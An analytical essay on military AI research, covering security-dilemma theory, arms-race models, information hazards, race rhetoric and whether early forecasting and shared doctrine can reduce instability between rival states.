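# Military AI Research, Arms Races and Strategic Forecasting

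## Security dilemmas, arms races and military AI research

Military AI research is work by governments and their contractors to use artificial intelligence to design weapons, operate them or plan for war. A common fear is that this work will become an arms race, in which rivals build up their military capabilities faster than in ordinary modernisation, each at least partly in response to the other. Analysts disagree about whether today's competition meets that definition. Strategic forecasting means systematically judging which capabilities will exist in future, what rivals are building, and how both will change the balance of power.

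Two questions connect these subjects. The first is whether a government speeds up its military research after someone shows it an advanced AI capability or gives it access to one ("exposure"), and whether its rivals then do the same. The second is whether early forecasts, together with ideas about danger and restraint that rivals share, can give states the time and the motive to avoid such a race. The questions overlap because a forecast is itself a form of exposure. If a defence ministry is told that AI will make submarines easy to find within fifteen years, it learns of both a threat to its own fleet and an opportunity against all others. A forecast meant to calm a competition may therefore prompt the ministry to start a new research programme.

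### The security dilemma

The theory behind both questions is much older than AI. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group worries about attack or domination by the others, so it acquires power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power, even if none of them wants a war. Herz called this the security dilemma and regarded the atomic standoff of his day as its most extreme form.

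Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. One of his examples is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size inevitably threatened any country with a coast to raid, trade to cut or colonies to isolate, whatever Britain intended.

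Jervis used a simple game, the Stag Hunt, to explain why states ever cooperate. If all the hunters hold their posts, they eat venison, the outcome everyone likes best. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal, and a hunter who stays while another leaves gets nothing. When the choice is whether to arm, each state likes mutual restraint best, then arming alone, then both sides arming, and likes holding back while its rival arms least.

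Put illustrative payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on those outcomes, and let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is the better bet whenever p is above one half. Now suppose that falling behind would be a catastrophe, worth −7 instead of 1. The threshold jumps to nine in ten. The rival is no more hostile than before; the state simply has more to lose by trusting it. (In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side would most like to arm alone, restraint never pays in a single round, though it can when the game repeats.)

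Jervis thought this fear of being exploited was the strongest driver of the security dilemma, and he saw it in the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters believed catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets built the bomb first. The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still recommended opposite research programmes.

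### Jervis's four cases

The security dilemma is worse in some periods than in others, and Jervis traced much of the difference to two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is whether the technology of the day makes it easier to attack or to defend. He divided it into two questions. One is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking force. The other is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces already in hand.

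The cost of defence relative to offence matters most for arms races. If fifty cents of defence cancels a dollar of offence, a state can answer a rival's $100 increase with $50, the rival needs to add at most $25 in reply, and the exchange dies away. If it takes $1.20 to cancel a dollar, the state responds to the $100 with $120, and the rival responds with $144. These figures are invented, but Jervis argues that this damping effect is why states can probably avoid a race when defence is cheap. The advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis, when a government with vulnerable forces may feel that it has to use them or lose them.

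Jervis's other variable is distinguishability, which is whether an observer can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one. When the two look different, peaceful states can recognise each other, an aggressor's purchases give warning, and governments can agree to ban the weapons that are useful for attack. Jervis acknowledged that the line is not always clear. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons, which seem obviously defensive.

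Together the two variables give four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 comes close. | The dilemma persists, but rivals can be reasonably secure at the same time. Most of history looks like this. |
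| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get warning and must watch closely. | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

Beliefs about a technology matter as well as the technology itself. European leaders before 1914 armed and mobilised because they expected attack to bring quick victory. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. According to Jervis, the same decade would have been doubly stable if leaders had understood the weapons they already had.

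### Where AI belongs in the table

Hickey (2024), who wrote *The GPT Dilemma* at OpenAI, argues for the upper row. The paper is about foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on vast quantities of data and then adapt to many tasks. Because these models are so general, they are useful across an economy and also easy to adapt for military use. Computing power meant for climate modelling can run military simulations, a model trained to help with medical diagnosis can help with battlefield triage, and software tuned for commercial logistics can manage military supplies. A foreign observer who sees the data centre, or even the model, therefore learns little about which of these uses its owner intends.

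Jervis asked whether an observer can tell defence from offence. Hickey raises a slightly different question, which the observer has to answer first, about whether civilian work can be told apart from military work.

The ambiguity has limits, some of which Hickey acknowledges. Turning a civilian model into a military system still takes research, testing and work to fit it to existing equipment, and the longer that takes, the easier it is for outsiders to notice. AI can also search large amounts of information for signs of military activity, which might make rivals easier to assess. Hickey leaves open whether that gain outweighs the large volume of false information that the same models can produce. Low distinguishability seems a fair description of the models themselves, but it fits less well once a model is built into a particular weapon.

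It is harder to predict whether AI will favour attack or defence. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, link the future offence-defence balance to unanswered technical questions, including when AI will speed up militarily significant science and how far it will cut the cost of cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge it likely that smaller wars will accelerate military AI competition, because fighting shows which technologies work and helps them spread. But they say that whether this raises the risk of war between great powers depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack. They give probabilities for the direction of these effects but not for their size.

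The answer may also differ between AI that finds holes in an enemy's software, AI that guides missile interceptors and AI that detects submarines. So a person can be confident that an AI arms race is under way and still not know whether it is of the doubly dangerous kind.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

There are two standard views of how to respond when a rival steps up its military research. In the spiral model, the rival is afraid, so threats and build-ups provoke it further, and restraint and reassurance are safer. In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive and tempted by weakness, so strength is safer. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that both models trace war to a government that wrongly expects its policy to win compliance. The government's error is to threaten a frightened rival in the spiral model and to conciliate an aggressive one in the deterrence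 model.

Spirals worsen because a government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that everyone else knows it too. When a rival arms in reply, the government concludes that only an aggressor would have objected. Jervis found this reasoning in the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, said that any nation that felt the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no man pursues.

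German rearmament in the 1930s shows why the choice of model matters, since it determined whether Germany's new divisions seemed to call for reassurance or early resistance. British leaders, influenced by their view of how the First World War began, thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances and tried to satisfy them. Jervis argued that this policy would have been well designed to avoid a needless conflict if Germany had wanted only security. Given Germany's actual aims, it helped destroy Europe. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, adds that Britain and France would have fought much sooner, with the balance in their favour, if they had understood Hitler. But he does not think the case vindicates the deterrence model either, because the opponents of appeasement failed to see that only war would stop Hitler.

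Governments rarely know which case they are in. Jervis (2001) observed in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile acts can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, and he doubted that even the archives would settle the matter for the Cold War. He also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but changing technology, shifts in relative power or their own demanding standards of security put that bargain out of reach. In another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, "spiral model" refers only to conflicts that misperception feeds, while those that grow out of security competition are called "tragic spirals".

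This distinction matters for forecasting because better information can correct a government's mistaken view of a rival, but it helps much less when both governments understand each other correctly and are still afraid.

### Three government uses of AI

"Military AI" covers at least three activities. Governments can use AI in weapons science to help researchers discover and design things. They can build it into weapons to recognise targets or steer drones. They can also use it in planning and forecasting, to compare courses of action or predict a rival's next move. Hickey lists all three among AI's military applications. Pruet and colleagues set aside narrow functions such as late-phase targeting because they think general systems that speed up science and improve planning may change the balance of power more.

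AI affects arms races most directly through weapons science. In a thought experiment that they do not present as a prediction, Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The next ten years would then bring a century's worth of progress. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, which will carry American nuclear missiles, is first deployed, detection science would be fifty years ahead of what planners expected at the end of that submarine's life.

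Jervis based his doubly stable nuclear world on the example of missile submarines. They can retaliate but are of little use for hunting each other, so neither side needs to match the other's numbers. This depends on anti-submarine technology being inadequate. If detection became very effective, offence and defence would still look different, but offence would have the advantage. Jervis thought this unlikely, but he saw that it would make such a world unstable.

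He had also noticed that research makes it harder for states to show good faith. A state could give up anti-submarine research altogether, but then it would not know whether its own submarines were safe. It therefore has a sound defensive reason to study how to find submarines, and its rival cannot verify that this is the reason. If the research were done by a general AI model otherwise used for battery chemistry, instead of by a naval laboratory, the rival might not even see that it was happening.

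AI inside weapons is somewhat easier to monitor. A state has to buy and deploy a drone fleet before it can use one, and because procurement is slow and hard to disguise, it gives other states the warning that Jervis valued. The delay also limits the military effect of faster science, since laboratories could be decades ahead of what shipyards can build. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

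The use of AI for planning and forecasting may also affect arms races. If it helps a government judge a rival's programme accurately, that government has less need to assume the worst. But a government that trusts a bad forecast may race against a programme that does not exist.

### Five disputed points

Someone who expects exposure to set off a race and someone who puts their hopes in forecasting can agree on nearly all of this theory. They part on five points, most of them matters of evidence:

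1. Exposure to advanced AI may speed up military programmes, or budgets, institutions and earlier plans may set the pace whatever anyone shows the government.
2. Rivals may respond to each other's programmes, or each may mostly follow its own ambitions and domestic politics.
3. Information about a rival's capability may calm a fearful state, or it may reveal a weakness to exploit or a threat to forestall, a problem that game theorists have modelled formally.
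4. Strategic forecasts may be good enough to act on, or their errors may cause the build-ups that forecasters hoped to prevent.
5. Shared doctrine may hold when restraint becomes expensive, or rivals may keep to it only while it costs them little.

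## The case that giving governments advanced AI speeds up an arms race

People who expect that giving governments advanced AI will set off an arms race usually argue that officials will see what it can do and revise their idea of what is possible. The officials will then fund military research that uses the AI and classify the results. A rival that notices or suspects this work will start or expand its own programme in response.

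The argument holds only if all four transitions happen. If each had a 70% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), all four would happen only about a quarter of the time. But many governments are seeing many systems, so the chain has many chances to complete, and one completed chain may be enough to start a race.

### From a demonstration to a rival's reply

The argument assumes that seeing a capability changes minds in a way that reading about it does not. One national security expert told Pruet and colleagues, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Pruet and colleagues conclude that officials need safe settings in which to try the technology themselves. Someone worried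 about an arms race could agree that officials have a visceral belief gap but fear that letting them try the technology would speed up the race.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give a reason for that fear. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. This disbelief may make officials underestimate the risk of losing control of AI, but it may also make them less likely to attack a rival's programme. A convincing demonstration could make them take the risk more seriously, but also make them more likely to attack.

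Officials who change their minds must then be able to pay for research, and their armed forces must be able to use the results. Money may be the easier part. Pruet and colleagues put the US Defense Department's 2025 spending on research, development, testing and evaluation at about $140 billion, and they cite an estimate that private American investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. The builders of the atomic bomb had to create an industry first, but a defence ministry today can buy access to what private investors have already funded. It is harder for armed forces to absorb the results, as Danzig warned.

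For the race to speed up, the rival also has to learn something about what the government is doing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that any state could hide a project to build superintelligence, because its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity would reveal it. But Pruet and colleagues think outsiders might find it essentially impossible to see an advance made inside a small data centre. Both can be right, because training a frontier model is conspicuous, while researchers could ask the finished model about submarine detection without attracting attention.

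Suspicion alone is enough to keep an arms race going. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so two governments could look at the same programme and disagree about who is ahead. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, or from the race itself.

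Finally, the rival must see more danger in waiting than in responding, whether by building its own programme, stealing the results or attacking. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI's benefits grow gradually with computing power, a state that is behind has little reason to attack, since war would harm it more than being behind. If a small lead brings a sudden and decisive advantage, the same state may prefer preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. A state that believes it has time to respond is less likely to attack. This last step therefore depends on how large and sudden an advantage the rival expects a lead to bring, which it may have to guess.

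### A century of science in a decade

Unlike military production, military research can devalue weapons that a rival already has at sea. This is the danger in the undersea-sensing example from Pruet and colleagues, in which a century of progress takes place between 2030 and 2040, within the service life of the submarines now planned.

Hidden missile submarines are central to the nuclear deterrence of Russia and three NATO countries. Researchers have long tried to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance that a submarine's metal hull makes and combine it with other signals. Detectors made with superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance, are exceptionally sensitive to these disturbances, but they need extreme cold. Generative AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although nobody has confirmed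 a breakthrough. Such a superconductor would make large networks of submarine detectors more practical.

It would also have many civilian uses, so a rival that learned of the research would again struggle to tell what it was for.

The need for human scientists has so far limited how fast military research could go. Pruet and colleagues note that this need also made science more transparent, which helped stability. A state that wanted to work ten times faster had to find many more scientists, and other states had a chance of noticing. AI could remove both the limit on speed and the warning that recruitment gave other states.

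Experts disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science, and very few measurements exist to settle the question. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science down by helping researchers make better predictions from flawed theories.

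Even if AI did make the thinking ten times faster, sensors might not be finished ten times sooner. Suppose that half the time in a sensing programme goes on building equipment and testing it at sea, and that AI speeds up only the other half. The programme then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, and a decade yields about 18 years of progress instead of 100. Navies would still have to revise their plans, but they would have much longer to do it.

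### A faster race and a larger race

"Speeding up an arms race" can mean that rivals reach the same level of arms sooner, or that they carry on to a higher one. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who applied mathematics to the causes of war, wrote down a simple equation that separates the two. For each state:

change in arms = k × rival's arms − a × own arms + g

Here k is how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms, a is how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back, and g is any motive to arm that does not depend on the rival's arms, such as ambition or an old grievance.

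Suppose two identical states have a = 0.5, k = 0.3 and g = 10, with time measured in years. If each has x units of arms, growth stops when 0.3x − 0.5x + 10 = 0, which gives x = 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50. If both start from zero, the gap between their current level and 50 halves about every three and a half years. The table shows the results for other values.

| Change | a | k | g | Each state settles at | Time to cover half the remaining distance |
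|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 50 | 3.5 years |
| Everything runs ten times faster | 5 | 3 | 100 | 50 | About 4 months |
| Each state reacts more strongly | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 100 | 7 years |
| Each state reacts more strongly still | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | No ceiling | None |
| Arms become less of a burden | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | No ceiling | None |
| Reaction and ambition run ten times faster, restraint does not | 0.5 | 3 | 100 | No ceiling | None |

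All of these figures are illustrative, and the units of arms are arbitrary. The equation also does not account for discoveries that can make existing arms worthless.

The model is still useful for sorting out what people fear. If exposure to AI makes everything run ten times faster, the race grows no larger, but diplomats have far less time to intervene. That result requires restraint to speed up too, so treasuries, legislatures and treaty negotiators would have to work ten times faster along with the laboratories, which is hard to imagine. If AI speeds up only reaction and ambition, the race no longer has an upper limit.

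Exposure could also raise k alone by making each government more afraid of the other. The race would then grow larger even if no laboratory worked any faster. If k reached a, which is 0.5 here, the race would grow without limit. How strongly real rivals react to each other is disputed.

### Attention hazards

Exposure to an idea can matter even if a government learns no secrets from it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea adds to the risk, even if the idea is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search for the ones that work, so anyone who narrows the options does part of that search for them. For instance, a public debate that concentrates on defending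 against viral attacks may lead an adversary to think viruses are more promising than explosives or chemical weapons.

The same reasoning applies to submarine detection. Anyone can read about magnetic detection, but if an AI developer picks undersea sensing out of hundreds of possible uses and shows it to a defence ministry, both the ministry and any rival that hears about the briefing learn which use to investigate first.

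Bostrom also explains why a country with a military lead might want to do research slowly. Its discoveries leak, and the leaks may get worse as the lead grows. If it can keep only about one generation of weapons secret from its enemies, inventing new generations faster does not lengthen its lead, and both sides get weapons that may make war more destructive sooner than they otherwise would. For example, a country already far superior in conventional arms could harm itself by rushing to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could have built one.

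There are exceptions. A country that is behind may need research to catch up, and a leading country may stay ahead by making steady discoveries. Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious these hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. The concept shows that a demonstration can do harm without revealing a secret, but not that demonstrations usually do harm.

### Talk of a race

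The words used to describe a demonstration may matter as much as the capability it shows. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. The dangers they consider include conflict and pressure to cut corners on safety and governance. They accept that the rhetoric reflects some real changes, such as competition between firms for scarce researchers and China's announced ambitions. They also look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. In Richardson's terms, race talk can raise k, and it can also make a state react to arms that its rival does not have.

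In later work quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, saying that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by one of his co-authors, gives examples. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

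The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI called for more spending to counter China. Their lobbying may have contributed to the increase, but it is unclear how much, because China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and the rapid progress in AI could also have raised spending.

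Transformer also reports that the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan during a 2025 conference in Shanghai. The plan's first line declares that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but it is plausible that a government's rhetoric aimed at its own voters can weaken advocates of restraint in a rival country.

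Race talk may also change how much danger a government accepts from its own systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) contrasts today's AI developers with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. During the nuclear arms race, Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. The paper argues that AI developers now invoke a supposed race with China to hurry models into military use without any agreed risk threshold. This could weaken the armed forces, because adversaries would exploit the models' flaws. Khlaaf and Myers West are as sceptical of warnings about "existential" risk as they are of the race, so they would probably reject much of what other critics of racing argue about superintelligence.

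### The Manhattan Trap and the triple risk

Katzke and Futerman argue that people who want the United States to race to superintelligence should oppose racing, given their own beliefs. These people believe that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that other states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman do not argue that these beliefs are true. To confer such an advantage, the AI would have to improve very suddenly and be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

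Rivals who understood the stakes would see a state's superintelligence project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it finished. Katzke and Futerman think the state could not avoid this by hiding the project. It could avoid an attack if its rivals thought they might win the race, but then the race would be so close that no state could slow down for safety without risking defeat. The remaining possibility is that the rivals have not understood what superintelligence would mean. That contradicts the reason for racing, and exposure to advanced AI would help them understand.

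If a rival's spies can steal the research, the rival can keep up with little effort, but if they can't, it has more reason to use force. A state that avoided these dangers could still lose control of its AI, which is more likely when capabilities increase suddenly. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", another name for the Stag Hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did, but their text requires the order given here.) Under the corrected payoffs, holding back is the better bet if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one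 in nine. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement.

This result depends heavily on assigning a payoff of zero to a state whose rival has a decisive advantage. The model's own assumptions imply that such a state would rate its position much lower. If the payoff is −90 instead, the threshold rises to 92%. If mutual racing is also worth −80 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 56%. So restraint is much easier to sustain if both governments believe that a race would end almost as badly for them as defeat.

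Another of their examples shows how exposure could make a race more likely. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not. If it considers both outcomes equally terrible, it will build one. A briefing that raises its estimate of the second risk but not the first gives it more reason to build.

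Rendall and colleagues also argue against racing. They warn of a "triple risk" that the United States could lose the race, the race could cause a war, and humans could lose control of AI. Competition increases the third risk because it takes time and resources away from safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

They are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over computing that looks harmless. That might change if one side could see the other's AI improving itself very rapidly. They also report political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But an unfounded fear of a first strike can still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

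They argue that China does not obviously appear to be racing to build superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to start if the American narrative of an AI race takes hold.

### "They would find out anyway"

The main objection to this argument is that governments will learn what AI can do no matter who briefs them. Pruet and colleagues estimate that roughly one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models, and government agencies are already customers. Withholding a demonstration would then only delay a government's learning of a capability, and the government might first learn of it when a rival uses it. Concealment can also backfire, because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, and it became a bestseller.

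A delay is useful, however, if somebody uses it to prepare. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break widely used encryption. No such computer existed, and in 2015 the US standards agency NIST announced a competition to develop replacements. Pruet and colleagues stress that even after trusted replacements were available, organisations would have needed many years to adopt them. If research runs ten times faster, a one-year delay holds back ten years of progress at the old rate, so short delays could become more valuable. The benefit is lost if the delay also keeps defenders from preparing, as when a navy can't protect its submarines against a new detection method because nobody has told it the method exists.

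A developer's framing also matters, because officials who would have learned about AI anyway would not necessarily have learned the same things. A developer can present a new model as a lead over China, or present it with evidence of how it fails and how hard it is to control. These briefings favour opposite policies. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the first would make officials think China is more likely to build superintelligence, and the second would make them think building it themselves is more dangerous.

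No single developer controls the timing of briefings, though. Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse" in AI development, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone, and the same problem applies to briefings. If five laboratories each had an independent 20% chance of giving a ministry an alarming demonstration in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 67%. One laboratory's silence therefore causes little delay unless the others are silent too. A laboratory has more influence over how the technology is presented, since it can show officials the dangers that a competitor would leave out of a sales pitch.

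## The case that early forecasting and shared doctrine reduce instability

If an AI developer briefs officials on a model's dangers as well as its capabilities, their government might become more careful instead of more competitive. Advocates of forecasting build on that possibility. They want governments to learn what AI may make possible before any of them has those capabilities. They also want rivals to develop shared doctrine, meaning common ideas about how states may use a technology and what would be dangerous.

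Proponents expect early forecasting and shared doctrine to reduce instability in four ways. Armed forces would have time to adapt before an advance arrives. Rival planners would have less need to assume the worst about each other. Rivals would discover shared dangers early enough to avoid them. In a crisis, both governments would have common terms to describe what was happening.

### Time to adapt

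Pruet and colleagues use Shor's code-breaking method as their example of lead time. Defenders seem to have had generous warning, since about twenty years passed before NIST announced its competition for replacement encryption methods. But an eavesdropper can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a machine can read them, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

Suppose a computer that can break a ministry's current encryption is 20 years away, the ministry's secrets have to last 15 years, and replacing the encryption takes 10 years. Any secret sent under the old system after year 5 will become readable too soon, so the ministry has to finish by year 5 and should have started five years ago. These figures are invented, but the United States keeps some information secret for 50 or 75 years, so real deadlines can be even earlier.

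The same reasoning applies to ships and missiles. Pruet and colleagues say that much of the debate about when far more capable AI will arrive is now over whether it will take two years or ten. Both are short compared with the time security institutions need to change. A navy that takes fifteen years to redesign its submarines should begin now whichever estimate is right, so a forecast can be useful without being precise to the year.

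Forecasters can sometimes also estimate a date. Pruet and colleagues mention a scenario in which AGI requires a training run 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. If training runs grow four- or fivefold a year, as the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024, they will reach that scale in five or six years. If growth slows to a doubling each year, they will take more than eleven. Nobody knows whether 2,500 is right, but planners can at least track the growth rate.

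Cryptography is an unusually easy case, though. Defenders knew from Shor's method which codes would fail and why, and mathematicians could work on replacements without owning a quantum computer. A country that replaces its own encryption also poses little threat to anyone else, whereas a navy with early warning about submarine detection may try to find its rival's submarines first. Forecasters had their twenty years only because Shor had already made the discovery, which was itself a surprise. Pruet and colleagues list quantum code-breaking among the advances that people did not see coming, along with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and generative AI.

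### "A period of false stability"

Lead time helps governments only if they use it, and Pruet and colleagues fear that they are wasting it because experts disagree so widely. Scientists can't say whether AI will soon produce discoveries that undermine today's defences, and defence officials can't say whether it will give one side a decisive edge in planning. Expensive preparations therefore look premature, so nobody makes them. The resulting calm may be what Pruet and colleagues call "a period of false stability".

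If governments are postponing military AI programmes because they are uncertain about the technology, one plausible outcome is that a demonstration removes the doubt for all of them at once. Several would then start their programmes in the same year, each afraid that the others had started first. The shock would be smaller if they had prepared gradually. But this argument assumes that uncertainty is what holds governments back. If the real obstacles are budgets and habit, better forecasts will change little.

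The paper draws on interviews with 18 named people. They include H. R. McMaster, a former US national security adviser; Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence for policy; Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser; and Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND. Four others work at Los Alamos and Sandia, two US nuclear weapons laboratories.

Interviews like these are good evidence of what experienced American officials worry about and where their institutions get stuck. None of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident of predicting AI's effects, which supports the claim that uncertainty is deep. But a former official's opinion cannot settle whether AI will speed up weapons science. All 18 interviewees work at American institutions, so their views provide little evidence of whether the Chinese and Russian governments are also waiting. If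 Beijing is already adapting, the problem is American delay rather than false stability.

OpenAI also has an interest in the answer. All of the paper's authors work there, as does one interviewee, its chief economist Aaron Chatterji. The paper recommends that AI laboratories supply the missing technical information and that officials get more direct experience of the technology. A company that provided both would be advising governments about a product it also sells to them.

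Pruet and colleagues compare the laboratories' role to that of the nuclear scientists whose technical advice informed Cold War deterrence. Unlike those scientists, the laboratories sell a commercial product to the public. This conflict of interest is a good reason for outsiders to run the large studies of AI's effect on science that the paper calls for. It does not make the paper's argument wrong, and a company that cared only about sales could have written something less alarming about the nuclear balance.

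### Fewer worst-case assumptions

When planners do not know what weapons a rival has, they often prepare for more than it probably has. In November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be a missile for intercepting American warheads above the atmosphere. According to a history cited in *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), analysts believed that this system, called Galosh, used an interceptor with "two or three" stages. They could tell even less from the parade about how well it would work.

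Suppose American planners wanted 100 warheads to get through. If they thought Soviet interceptors might stop anything from 10% to 80% of an attack, a cautious planner would prepare for 80% and ask for 500 warheads. If better intelligence narrowed the range to between 10% and 20%, 125 would be enough. If the Americans built 500, Soviet planners would see the extra 375 but not the reasoning behind them, and would have to decide how to respond. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, called this pattern "an action-reaction phenomenon".

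For AI, Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that might narrow such ranges. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality over a sustained period. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time a government needs to turn its country's computers to a national purpose. A country with scattered commercial data centres might have plenty of computing power but need months to mobilise it. A rival that knew this would have less reason to treat every data centre as a military one.

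More precise estimates are not always lower. If Galosh really could have stopped 80% of an attack, good intelligence would have justified all 500 warheads. Pruet and colleagues also warn that a clearer view can make a government confident of victory and so encourage adventurism.

### A common interest between enemies

The idea that enemies might help each other avoid such mistakes was unusual in the 1950s. Jervis (1991) recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that Americans usually saw military policy and disarmament as separate, if not opposed. Anyone who claimed that the United States shared interests with Moscow risked seeming soft on communism.

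In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that the two sides had a common interest in the area where their conflict seemed sharpest, their armed forces. They treated arms control as a part of sound military policy that did not have to mean fewer weapons. In *The Future of Arms Control*, Schelling (1961) listed its aims as making war less likely, limiting any war that did occur, and reducing the costs and risks of preparing for one.

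Their main concern was surprise attack. Suppose a country loses 50 units in a war if it strikes first, 100 if its rival does, and nothing if there is peace. Striking becomes the better choice once the country thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to attack. Its preparations then alarm the rival, and two governments that both want peace can frighten each other into war. If the country protects its missiles so well that it would lose only 55 units when struck first, the threshold rises to about 91%.

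A country can therefore be safer when its enemy's weapons are harder to destroy. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, most senior American officers found this idea odd. It seemed to mean that perhaps they should not aim at Soviet missiles or defend American cities. Analysts now use "strategic stability" to mean a condition in which no state gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) notes that Americans have long presented it as both the goal and the great achievement of their nuclear policy.

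Jervis points out that the early theory ignored how good a state expects peace to be. That expectation may matter a great deal for AI. If a government believes that it is losing an AI race and that peace on those terms will leave it 30 worse off, the threshold in the example falls from 50% to 29%. With well-protected missiles, it falls from 91% to 80%, so protecting weapons removes only part of the motive to attack.

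Early study can reveal dangers that rivals share. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later became Kennedy's science adviser, was staff director of the 1957 Gaither study of how the United States could survive a nuclear war. The work convinced him that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life while the Soviet Union kept matching American efforts, and that both countries would suffer terribly. He became involved in disarmament. The committee's report, however, called for more missiles and a large programme of fallout shelters.

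The clearest shared danger from AI is that people lose control of a system, which Rendall and colleagues count among the risks of a race. A government can want its rival's AI to stay under control without trusting that rival.

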